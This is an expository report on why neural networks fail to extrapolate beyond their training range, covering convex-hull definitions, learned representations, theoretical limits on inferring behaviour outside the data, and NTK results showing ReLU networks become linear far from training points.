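# Why neural networks fail beyond their training range, and how learned representations change that

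## What counts as extrapolation, and what a representation is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Networks classify photographs, translate text and predict the shapes of proteins, and they usually do well on new inputs that resemble their examples. They often do badly on inputs that are larger, longer or more extreme than any example. Prediction inside the region that the examples cover is called interpolation, and prediction outside it is called extrapolation. These definitions work as a first approximation, but it is hard to say where the region ends when an input consists of thousands of numbers.

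This difficulty doesn't arise when the input is a single number. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The networks did so between −5 and 5, the range of the training examples, but their answers drifted away from the correct ones beyond that range in both directions. The task was simple, and many of the networks could have computed the right answer for every input with different weights.

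### How a network is fitted

Training uses pairs of an input x and the output y that the network should produce for it. The network computes an output f(x), and a loss function reduces the mismatch to a single number, commonly the average squared difference between f(x) and y. For each adjustable constant, or parameter, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Trask and colleagues repeated this step 10,000 times for each network. After training, the modeller tests the network on examples that were not used to fit it. These usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a good test score is evidence only about inputs from that source.

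The simplest kind of neural network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a stack of layers that numbers pass through in one direction. Each layer computes σ(Wx + b), in the notation of *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026). It forms weighted sums of its inputs x using the weights W, adds a constant from b to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the results. Without σ, the whole stack would amount to one linear formula, however many layers it had. The most common σ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is straight on either side of a kink, so a ReLU network with one input produces a line made of straight segments, and one with two inputs produces a surface made of flat facets. Freeborn fitted a small MLP to 262,144 points sampled from a formula for a hilly landscape, and the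 learned landscape is visibly a patchwork of flat pieces.

Two ReLUs are enough for the task that Trask and colleagues set, because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x for every number. A ReLU network can therefore represent the right answer, but training tends to miss it because the loss is the same for any function that agrees with it over the training range, from −5 to 5. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these equally good fits is its inductive bias. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), how the chosen fit continues past the data depends on the network's nonlinear function and hardly at all on the shape of the true function, unless the true function consists of straight pieces.

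### Representations, and how networks learn them without labels

A network's earlier layers turn each input into a new list of numbers, called a representation, before it reaches the last layer. The small model that computes the final prediction from the representation is called the readout. A person can also choose the representation by hand, by fixing a rule before any learning begins. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule a feature map. For example, a feature map might take the logarithm of x, or replace an angle x with the pair (sin x, cos x).

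It is often useful to train the encoder, which turns an input into a representation, separately from the readout, which makes predictions from that representation. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) did this with several of their models in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained an encoder on images without labels, then froze it and trained a small MLP on top to predict the object's size, position and other properties. Because the encoder was frozen, the MLP could use only the information already in the representation.

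An encoder trained this way needs a task other than matching labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Self-supervised learning gets this task from the data by having the network predict one part or view of an input from another. In their review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun divide these methods by whether the network must produce raw data or only representations.

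A reconstruction objective trains a network to reproduce raw data, such as an image, from a version that is corrupted, compressed or missing patches. The loss is the squared difference between the true and restored pixels, so every visible detail contributes to it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the common criticism that the network uses much of its capacity on texture, lighting and other fine detail that may be irrelevant to the quantity someone later wants to predict.

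A contrastive objective drops the pixels. It takes two views of one image, for instance two different crops, and pulls their representations together while pushing apart the representations of different images. A common version of the loss is

−log( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / Σₖ exp(f(x)·f(xₖ)) ),

where f is the encoder, x⁺ is the other view of x, and the sum runs over the images in the current batch. The product f(x)·f(x⁺) is large when the two representations point the same way, so the loss is small when the matching view stands out from the rest. The pushing apart is there for a reason. An encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would satisfy the pulling perfectly and be useless, a failure that goes by the name of collapse. The choice of views matters as well. If the two views differ in scale, training rewards a representation that ignores scale, and a readout that has to predict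 scale will then find little to work with.

Latent prediction also works on representations, but it has the network predict one from another. Its best-known family is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. As *VJEPA* (2026) describes it, a mask divides an image or video into a visible context c and a hidden target t. One encoder, f, processes the context and another, f′, processes the target. A predictor g then estimates the target's representation from the context's, with some extra information m about the target, such as its position. The loss, in the form that *DT-JEPA* (2026) gives, is

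‖g(f(c), m) − f′(t)‖².

Collapse is a risk here too, because the loss would be zero if both encoders always returned zero. One remedy is to update the target encoder only slowly, and another is to add a penalty that forces the representations to spread out. The method works at scale. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that V-JEPA 2, a version for video, was trained on more than a million hours of internet footage.

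Latent prediction is meant to make the encoder drop details that can't be predicted, such as the flicker of leaves, and keep what carries over from one part of a scene to another. The loss alone does not guarantee this. *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that the encoder supplies both the predictor's input and its target, so the predictor adapts to whatever the encoder keeps. Experiments are needed to find out whether the representation preserves a given property, such as a cyclist's speed.

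### The convex hull

For a network with one input, the training range is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. The usual generalisation to many inputs is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of the training points, with weights that are zero or more and sum to one. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) use a solver to search for weights that produce a new point. If none exist, the point lies outside the hull.

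An image is a single point in this geometry, with one coordinate per pixel value. A 28-by-28 greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a point in 784 dimensions. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, which covers ten classes of object, is a point in 3,072. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied the hull definition to such data and concluded that a new sample almost never falls inside the hull in more than about 100 dimensions.

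They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. It concerns N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions, and one more point drawn the same way. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The threshold is about 51 points for d = 20, about 670,000 for d = 50, and about 11 trillion for d = 100, which is far more than any collection of images contains. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem concerns the limit of large d and images do not fill a ball uniformly. The threshold grows so quickly because a point is outside the hull if there is even one direction, or weighted sum of its coordinates, in which it is more extreme than every training point, and there are more such directions in higher dimensions.

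Balestriero and colleagues then tested real images, and found that the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero long before they had included all the pixels. They expected the objection that networks do not work on pixels, so they repeated the measurement on representations with 512 coordinates, using only 10, 20 or 30 of them, picked at random. Some representations came from ResNet18, a common image network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and others from a random linear mixture of the pixels.

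| Images | Representation | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random mixture | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | trained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | random mixture | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | trained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | random mixture | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | trained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The percentages are the shares of test images inside the hull of the training images. Even for ImageNet, which has a million training images, 99% of the test images fell outside the hull when using just 30 of the 512 coordinates of the trained network's representation.

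The number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even when the data vary in far fewer independent ways. A few dozen underlying quantities may determine nearly everything about an image, in which case images lie on a thin curved sheet, or manifold, inside pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues tested the extreme case with artificial data, using points along a single winding curve, where one number fixes the position. They still needed exponentially more samples as the curve wound through more dimensions. When they confined the points to a flat four-dimensional space, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

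The theorem concerns where new inputs lie, not whether predictions there are correct, so it doesn't prove that networks extrapolate well in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't affect the failure that Trask and colleagues found, since in one dimension the hull is just the interval from −5 to 5. But image classifiers succeed on test images that are nearly all outside the hull, so being outside is a poor predictor of failure. Balestriero and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for better geometrical definitions.

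### How far outside, and outside of what

Much of the apparent paradox goes away once we measure how far test images lie outside the hull, rather than only checking whether they do. Earlier in 2021, in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh had already found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of its training set, and had computed the distances. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, measured as Euclidean distance between pixel values. That is about a quarter of the hull's greatest width (13,621 units) and less than the average distance between two training images (4,838 units). When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels at random, the distances to the hull became orders of magnitude larger.

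These distances are not negligible either. The closest pair of training images is only 701 units apart, and moving a test image onto the hull visibly alters the object in it. Yousefzadeh concludes that classifying the test images is moderate extrapolation, within the scope of what the training set shows, and quite unlike using a network trained on shoes to find tumours in a liver scan. That seems right, though it relies on "scope", rather than the hull, to mark the limits of what the training set covers.

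On data with fewer dimensions, the hull is of some use in predicting where a model will do worse. Barbiero and colleagues fitted three standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, to 109 public data sets and scored the test points inside and outside the hull separately. All three did modestly worse outside. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a random forest scored 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and logistic regression 0.82 and 0.78. Barbiero and colleagues also note that a point just outside the hull may be easier to classify than one inside it where training points are sparse, and that the hull becomes useless once there are more dimensions than samples, because almost every new point then falls outside it.

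Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) gives the most direct reply to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepting their geometry but disputing the space in which they apply it. For example, two neurons might each respond most strongly at a different point on a line. A new point between two training points on that line is inside their hull. But plotting the two neurons' responses against each other turns the line into an arc, and the hull of the two training points becomes the straight chord beneath it, so every point on the arc between them lies outside the hull.

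To see whether something similar happens in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot recorded the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A second network learned to compress these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct the original 128. With 8 numbers, and sometimes with 4, the frozen classifier was as accurate on the reconstructed values as on the originals. In the compressed spaces of up to 8 dimensions, nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images. At 16 dimensions only about half did, and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than hull membership did.

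Compressing data hard enough can make almost anything look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to flatten all the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the resulting pictures no longer showed this. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers the concern about compression, since the compressed data still held what the classifier needed. The philosopher Freeborn thinks both camps are probably right, because most predictions of deep networks are extrapolation by the hull in the original space and close to interpolation on the manifold. If so, the dispute is largely about which space to measure in.

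Engineers who need a practical boundary have moved in the same direction. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) suggests that the plain hull may be too restrictive in high dimensions and considers an enlarged one. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) uses the hull in the network's learned representation and notes that predictions for points close to it may still be reliable.

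### Range in terms of factors of variation

We can also define the space by the factors that produced the data. Schott and colleagues treat each image as the output of a fixed process, x = g(y), where y lists a few factors of variation such as the size, position and colour of an object. The training range is the region of factor values from which the training images come, and a test for extrapolation holds back every image in which at least one factor exceeds a chosen threshold. Because g is the same for all images, a network that had learned to invert it would predict the factors correctly on both sides of the threshold.

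Suppose the training images show a white heart on a black background, 10 to 20 pixels wide, at many positions in a frame of fixed size. A test image shows a heart 30 pixels wide in the middle. Each pixel in the test image is black or white, and the training images include both values at that spot. The heart's position is also within the training range, but its width is not. The test image is outside the hull in pixel space too, because its total brightness is greater than that of the brightest training image, and no mixture of training images can exceed that.

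So far, the pixel hull and the factor of size give the same result. They differ for a heart 15 pixels wide at a position between two that occurred in training. In terms of factors this is clearly interpolation, but the image is still outside the pixel hull. An image made only of pure black and pure white is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is a mixture of other corners. Every new image of this kind is therefore outside the hull, whether the heart is familiar in size or enormous. Since the pixel hull doesn't separate the easy case from the hard one, there is good reason not to use it here.

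In this report, the training range is the region of factor values that the training examples come from or, where the inputs are themselves a few meaningful numbers, the corresponding region of inputs. Interpolation is prediction inside that region, including any small gaps between training values, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Applying this definition requires knowing the factors, which is easy when a computer has drawn the images and difficult with photographs from the internet. New combinations of familiar values, such as a large heart after training on small hearts and large squares, are a borderline case. Schott and colleagues test these separately and call this composition.

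A factor may also never have varied. If every heart in the training data was white, the examples contain no information about the direction in which a grey one differs. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls going in such a direction hyperpolation and keeps "extrapolation" for going further in directions along which the data already vary. He argues that hyperpolation is sometimes possible. For example, the simplest explanation of a certain wavy curve is that it is a slice through a circular ripple, and the ripple then predicts heights everywhere off the slice. The wider definition used here counts hyperpolation as a kind of extrapolation in which there is no trend to continue.

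With the range defined this way, a representation can change what the readout has to do. In an example from Aguilar and colleagues, the training inputs run from −π to π and the test inputs from π to 3π, and the representation replaces each x with the pair (sin x, cos x). These pairs all lie on one circle, which the training inputs already cover, so the readout only has to interpolate even though the raw test inputs are outside the training range. Few feature maps achieve this. A logarithm, for example, maps training inputs between 1 and 2 to values between 0 and 0.69, and test inputs between 2 and 10 to values between 0.69 and 2.30, so the test inputs move closer to the training range but remain outside it.

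Even when a representation places a new input inside the region covered by the training data, the answer can be wrong. The circle suits a quantity that repeats every 2π, such as an idealised tide. It fails for a quantity that keeps growing, because 3π and π share a point on the circle and the readout must give both the same value. Training data from −π to π can be compatible with either kind of quantity.

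## Proof that data from a limited range cannot settle what lies outside it

For any training range, there are functions that agree inside it as closely as one likes but differ outside it by any amount. Aguilar and colleagues give the example of x² and 4^(x−1) with a training range from 1 to 2.

| x | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
| 4^(x−1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 262,144 |

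The functions are equal at both ends of the training range and never differ by more than about 0.26 inside it. Their root-mean-square difference there is 0.19, or 7.5% of the root-mean-square size of x². At x = 10, one is more than 2,600 times the other.

Perfect measurements would separate these two at x = 1.5, but no measurements within the training range can separate x² from x² + c·max(0, x − 2), where c is any constant. The added term is zero up to x = 2, so the two functions are equal over the whole training range, yet at x = 10 the second equals 100 + 8c, which can be any number. The added term is a ReLU multiplied by a constant, so any ReLU network that fits the data could contain such a unit, with its kink just past the last training point, and have the same training loss.

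### A ceiling on every test

Real measurements contain noise, which makes similar functions harder to tell apart. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues describes how much harder. Suppose the data come from one of two known functions, and a test has to name the right one. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions over the training range, n the number of samples, and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each output. Define

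t = √n · ε / σ.

Then any test that uses only data from the training range has a worst-case probability of at most Φ(t/2) of being right, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bound is on the worst case because a test that always names the first function is always right when that function is the true one and always wrong otherwise.

The proof treats the n measured outputs as a single point in n-dimensional space. Each candidate function predicts a particular point, and noise scatters the measured point around the true one equally in all directions, so the best strategy is to choose the function whose prediction is nearer. If the two predictions are a distance S apart, this strategy fails only when noise moves the point more than S/2 towards the wrong one, so the success rate is Φ(S/2σ). Over random draws of the inputs, S² averages nε². Because Φ(S/2σ)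 flattens as S² grows, variation in S² can only lower the average success rate. The average, and therefore the worst case, cannot exceed Φ(√n·ε/2σ).

For example, let ε be 0.01 and σ be 0.2. With 100 samples, t is 0.5 and the ceiling is Φ(0.25), or about 60%, which is little better than tossing a coin. With 10,000 samples, t is 5 and the ceiling is over 99%, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The change is gradual and occurs around n = (σ/ε)², which is 400 here and gives a ceiling of 69%.

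Ten thousand samples can separate these two functions, but they don't determine how the function continues outside the range. For another pair that differs by only 0.001 over the range, the ceiling is 60% again. If two functions differ only outside the range, ε is zero and the ceiling is 50% however many samples there are. The bound is also weak for x² and 4^(x−1) in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment, which had 150 samples and noise of 0.2. There t is about 11, so a good test could tell the two apart almost every time if they were the only candidates, but training doesn't restrict a network to those two functions.

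### Cross-validation, and a strip of data past the boundary

Modellers often choose between candidate models by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the training data into five parts, fit each candidate on four and measure its error on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. All five parts come from the training range, so Proposition 1 applies here, as it does to choosing by training loss or by error on a held-out set from the same source. Cross-validation is good at detecting errors between training points, but it cannot detect errors that occur only outside the training range.

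A few measurements from just outside the range can be much more useful. At x = 2.2, x² and 4^(x−1) differ by 0.44, more than anywhere between 1 and 2. Proposition 2 applies the earlier formula to a strip of such data. The best test is right with probability exactly Φ(t_V/2), where t_V is √n_V · ε_V / σ, n_V is the number of samples in the strip, and ε_V is the root-mean-square difference between the functions at those samples. If the difference grows by at least r for each unit of distance past the boundary, then ε_V is at least about rw/√3 for samples spread evenly over a strip of width w.

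In the example with noise of 0.2, suppose r is 1 and the strip is 0.5 wide. Then 25 samples from the strip are enough to choose the correct function more than 99.9% of the time. Inside the range, where the functions differ by 0.01, even 10,000 samples are not enough for that accuracy.

Aguilar and colleagues tried this on noisy samples of sin x, with 200 training samples between −π and 0 and a strip of 100 samples between 0 and π. They compared four feature maps, each with linear regression as the readout: the pair (sin x, cos x), the powers of x up to the seventh, the powers up to the ninth, and x itself. When they chose a map by its error on the strip, they picked the sine and cosine map in all 300 trials. With five-fold cross-validation, they picked it in 244 trials (81.3%) and one of the two polynomial maps in the other 56.

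This comparison favours the strip, which is as wide as the training range and supplies 100 labelled samples that cross-validation did not have. Narrower strips did worse. A strip 2.5% as wide as the training range led to the right choice in 65% to 78% of trials, depending on how many samples it held, which is below the rate for cross-validation. The rate rose to between 77% and 90% at 5% of the width, and to about 99% at 20%. The noise was also so low that the ceiling in Proposition 1 was no real constraint. Aguilar and colleagues attribute cross-validation's errors to overfitting by the polynomials, so the experiment supports using a strip more than it confirms the theorem.

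They also varied the strip's width, its number of samples and the noise together, in 144 combinations, and found that t_V predicted the outcome well. All 71 combinations with t_V of at least 6 beat cross-validation, but only 4 of the other 73 did. An ideal test between two known functions would need a t_V of only 1.8 to match the 81.3%, but choosing among four fitted models is harder.

Using a strip requires collecting data past the boundary, and it only moves the boundary farther out. A function that follows the sine up to π and then stays flat would do as well on this strip as the sine itself.

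### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

Proposition 1 resembles the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, which readers often take to mean that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain these theorems with an example about oatmeal. The oatmeal is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories, and an algorithm predicts each morning's result from the mornings before. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every algorithm is therefore wrong half the time.

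That average gives every history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified this assumption. They accept the weaker claim that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situations where another algorithm does well.

The no-free-lunch theorems cover every input missing from the training set, including those between training points, so under them interpolation is as hopeless as extrapolation. Assuming that the function is smooth removes this difficulty, because nearby inputs then have similar outputs. Proposition 1 does not average over possible worlds and needs only two functions, both of which can be perfectly smooth. Aguilar and colleagues point out that data from past the boundary can resolve the choice between these two functions, but would carry no information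 about any other input in the no-free-lunch setting, where all labellings are equally likely.

An algorithm's success depends on how well its inductive biases match the functions that actually occur, which *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes as alignment between the algorithm and the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this match is good for neural networks because real problems share a great deal of structure that suits their biases. This plausibly explains why networks interpolate well, but applying it to extrapolation means assuming that the match also holds in a region from which nobody has data.

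### Smoothness and simplicity as tie-breakers

Assuming that real quantities are smooth would rule out the function with a kink at x = 2, but not x² or 4^(x−1). Nor would it distinguish sin x from the sum of the first five nonzero terms of its Taylor series, a polynomial of degree 9. Between −π and π, their root-mean-square difference is only 0.0016, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

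All four of these functions are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Exact values of an analytic function on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere else. But real data contain error, and Trefethen (2019) proves in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* that with any error, however small, there is no limit on how wrong the continuation can be. Assuming that the function stays bounded in a surrounding region of the complex plane limits the error, though sometimes very little. In one standard case, a long strip of half-width 1 with data at one end, getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π requires data with 45,000 correct digits.

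Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, worked out the best possible accuracy when extrapolating from samples between −1 and 1, again for functions with a known bound. An error of size ε in the data becomes an error of roughly ε^α at a point x outside that range, where α falls from 1 at the boundary to 0 at a distance that depends on the function. For 1/(1 + x²), α reaches 0 at x = 1.41. By their formula, if the data have nearly 16 correct digits, the extrapolated value at x = 1.2 has only four or five, ignoring constant factors. They proved that no other procedure can do substantially better in general, so neural networks can't either. Beyond a certain number, more samples help only if the errors are random and average out.

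A more direct assumption is that the function's second derivative stays within the same limits outside the training range as inside it. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) uses limits of this kind on a function's derivatives to bound its values outside the range. For x², the second derivative is always 2, so the assumption gives exactly 100 at x = 10, which is correct. For 4^(x−1), the second derivative runs from about 1.9 to 7.7 over the training range, so the assumption puts the value at x = 10 between 110 and 294. The true value is 262,144, almost 900 times the upper limit. Data from the training range can't show whether the assumption holds beyond it.

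Preferring the simpler function does not settle the choice either, because which function is simpler depends on the representation. On a plot of log y against log x, x² is a straight line and 4^(x−1) is a curve, but the reverse is true on a plot of log y against x. A learner that prefers straight lines will therefore choose a different function depending on its feature map.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about language in 1955. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a version in which "grue" means green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every emerald seen before 2030 fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The second statement sounds contrived to us, but a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

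Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program doesn't avoid this problem, because the length depends on which operations the programming language treats as basic. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the usual defence, that the predictions from different languages converge as more data arrive. That requires seeing more of the sequence being predicted, so more data from a fixed training range would not make the predictions converge for inputs outside it.

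### What the proof leaves open

Proposition 1 shows that extrapolation needs an assumption from outside the training data. This assumption may come from the feature map, the kind of model or the training procedure. The proof doesn't identify which assumption a particular network relies on, or show that it is wrong. Networks with different feature maps can have nearly the same training error but very different errors outside the range. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) found that even networks with the same feature map that agreed in the training region tended to extrapolate differently, whatever the size of that region.

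A more restrictive model can remove the ambiguity and still be wrong. In the same paper's example, fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic function has exactly one best solution, but the line does not follow the curve outside the range. Similarly, Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider cross-validation a justified way to choose among models, but only relative to the models someone has supplied.

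## What trained networks do outside their range, and why

The training data don't determine the function outside their range, so its behavior there depends on how the network is built. For a ReLU network with one input, the function is a straight line past its last kink. With many inputs, the kinks become flat boundaries that divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the network computes a single linear formula plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. A convex region contains every point between any two of its points, so a straight path can't leave one and come back. Because the path enters each region at most once and there are finitely many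 regions, it must eventually stay in one.

### Straight pieces through a curve

Suppose the true function is x², the training points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the network joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Four ReLUs do this exactly:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) + 2·max(0, x − 3).

The four pieces have slopes of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Between 0 and 4 the fit is good, with a largest error of 0.25 halfway between training points. At x = 2.5, for example, the network returns 6.5, while the true value is 6.25. Beyond x = 3 every unit is on, so the slope stays at 7 and the network computes 7x − 12. At x = 10 it returns 58, while the true value is 100.

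More training points in the same range help a great deal inside it and hardly at all outside.

| Spacing of points | Largest error from 0 to 4 | Last slope | Prediction at x = 10 | Error at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 7 | 58 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 7.5 | 61 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 0.0156 | 7.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 7.9 | 63.4 | 36.6 |

With training points spaced h apart, the largest error inside the training range is h² times the second derivative, divided by 8. For x² this is h²/4, so halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. But the error at x = 10 is 36 + 6h, which stays above 36 however small h is, because the slope of the last segment approaches 8, the slope of x² at x = 4, without exceeding it. Even the tangent at x = 4 has an error of (x − 4)², which is 1 at x = 5 and 9,216 at x = 100.

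A trained network doesn't have to pass through the training points, and its kinks can be anywhere. *Exactness at Inference* reports results for networks with 12 hidden units, fitted to x² between −3 and 3. With 5 training points, the network had 10 kinks and an error of 0.399. With 150 points, it had 12 kinks, the most it could have, and an error of 0.052. The extra data mostly moved the kinks to better places within the range. A trained network's last slope can also be steeper than the tangent. In the example above, a slope of 14 from x = 4 would give the correct value, 100, at x = 10 but be wrong at every other point past 4.

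### How soon the straight line begins

Counting linear regions shows that the function eventually becomes straight, but not how far out this happens, since kinks beyond the data don't affect the training loss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, under idealised conditions, networks trained by gradient descent straighten out quickly as inputs move away from the training data.

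Their Theorem 1 concerns a ReLU network with two layers of weights, trained on squared error in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, its weights start at random values with a certain scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. So many weights share the work of fitting the data that each one barely moves. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model on a fixed set of features, one for each parameter θ, where the feature is the rate at which the output changes when θ changes. The similarity of two inputs is the product of their features, summed over all parameters:

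K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This is the neural tangent kernel. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs.

Theorem 1 takes any direction v and a point tv at distance t from the origin. As t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β·h

for any step h > 0, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The measured slope is within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε, so the gap between the two shrinks at a rate of O(1/t). Getting ten times closer to the final slope requires going about ten times farther out.

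The rate makes sense given where random kinks fall. Along the direction v, a hidden unit with weights w and bias b has its kink at t = −b/(w·v). If the weights and biases come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the share of units with kinks farther out than t is about 1/(πt), or 3% beyond t = 10 and 0.3% beyond t = 100. Training in this regime hardly moves the kinks, so few of them bend the line far out.

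Xu and colleagues also tested networks that do not meet these assumptions, with two or four layers, 64 to 512 units per layer and various learning rates and batch sizes. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to the network's predictions along each one, from the edge of the training range outwards. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, although their main text says "always". A curve can also have a high R². For example, x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.96. Still, the results suggest that these networks' predictions become nearly linear close to the training data.

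Such a network can therefore continue correctly only functions that are almost linear along every direction from the origin. After training on inputs between −1 and 1 or a smaller range, the networks failed outside that range on quadratic functions and sums of cosines. They also failed on sums of square roots, which need inputs of zero or more. With suitable settings they succeeded on the sum of absolute values |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which has kinks but is linear along every ray from the origin. For functions with kinks, the training data must also include the kinks. *Exactness at Inference* gives the example of a fifty-tooth sawtooth, which a ReLU network can represent exactly but can't continue after training on three of the teeth.

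Theorem 1 concerns inputs far from the origin, but inputs near the origin can also be outside the training range. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) examines the case where all the training data lie very far away in one direction and the new input is near zero. There the infinitely wide network approaches a quadratic function instead of a linear one. Random kinks can also explain this, because they are most common near the origin, and many small, evenly spread kinks add up to a smooth bend. Shifting all the inputs by a constant can therefore change how the network extrapolates, even though the shift carries no information.

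### When the target really is linear

If the true function is linear, the network should continue in a straight line, but it still needs the right slope in every direction. Consider a network with one input and two units, f(x) = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x). Training data with positive x determine a but not b, so the network may be right for every positive number and still wrong for every negative one. Ordinary linear regression avoids this problem because it uses a single slope for both sides.

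Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives a condition under which a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime extrapolates a linear function g(x) = β·x correctly. The theorem assumes that the training distribution covers a connected set that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a cube or a sphere around the origin. As the number of training examples grows, the network's function then converges to g everywhere, including far from the data.

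With d inputs, 2d training examples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. For two inputs, these could be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Xu and colleagues checked this by computing the infinitely wide network's predictions directly for 100 randomly rotated training sets, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

Finite networks behaved similarly. After training with every input between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10, they predicted linear functions accurately out to 20 or 50. Errors were much larger when the first input had the same value in every training example, or when some inputs were only ever positive. This matters in practice because quantities such as mass and viscosity are never negative, so raw measurements do not surround the origin. Subtracting the averages from the inputs and outputs can fix that, but not if the training data still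 lacks some directions. For example, if two inputs always rise together, the data has no examples of one rising while the other falls.

### Other nonlinear functions

Replacing the ReLU changes how the network continues. Xu and colleagues tried tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, as well as cosine and squaring, and found that networks extrapolated well when the nonlinear function resembled the true one. Each had its own restrictions:

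- Tanh networks continued a tanh function correctly only if the training range was wide enough.
- Squaring worked for quadratic targets with two layers but not with four, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers.
- Cosine networks were so hard to train that the comparison covers only one or two inputs and leaves out the runs that fitted poorly.

These successes depend on knowing the form of the answer in advance.

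*Exactness at Inference* compares three more common activation functions, using networks with 64 hidden units fitted to x² between −3 and 3. All three fit the training range almost exactly. A ReLU network whose slope near x = 3 is about 6 continues roughly as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends, and the network using it levels off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These levels have little to do with x², which equals 9 at the edge of the training range.

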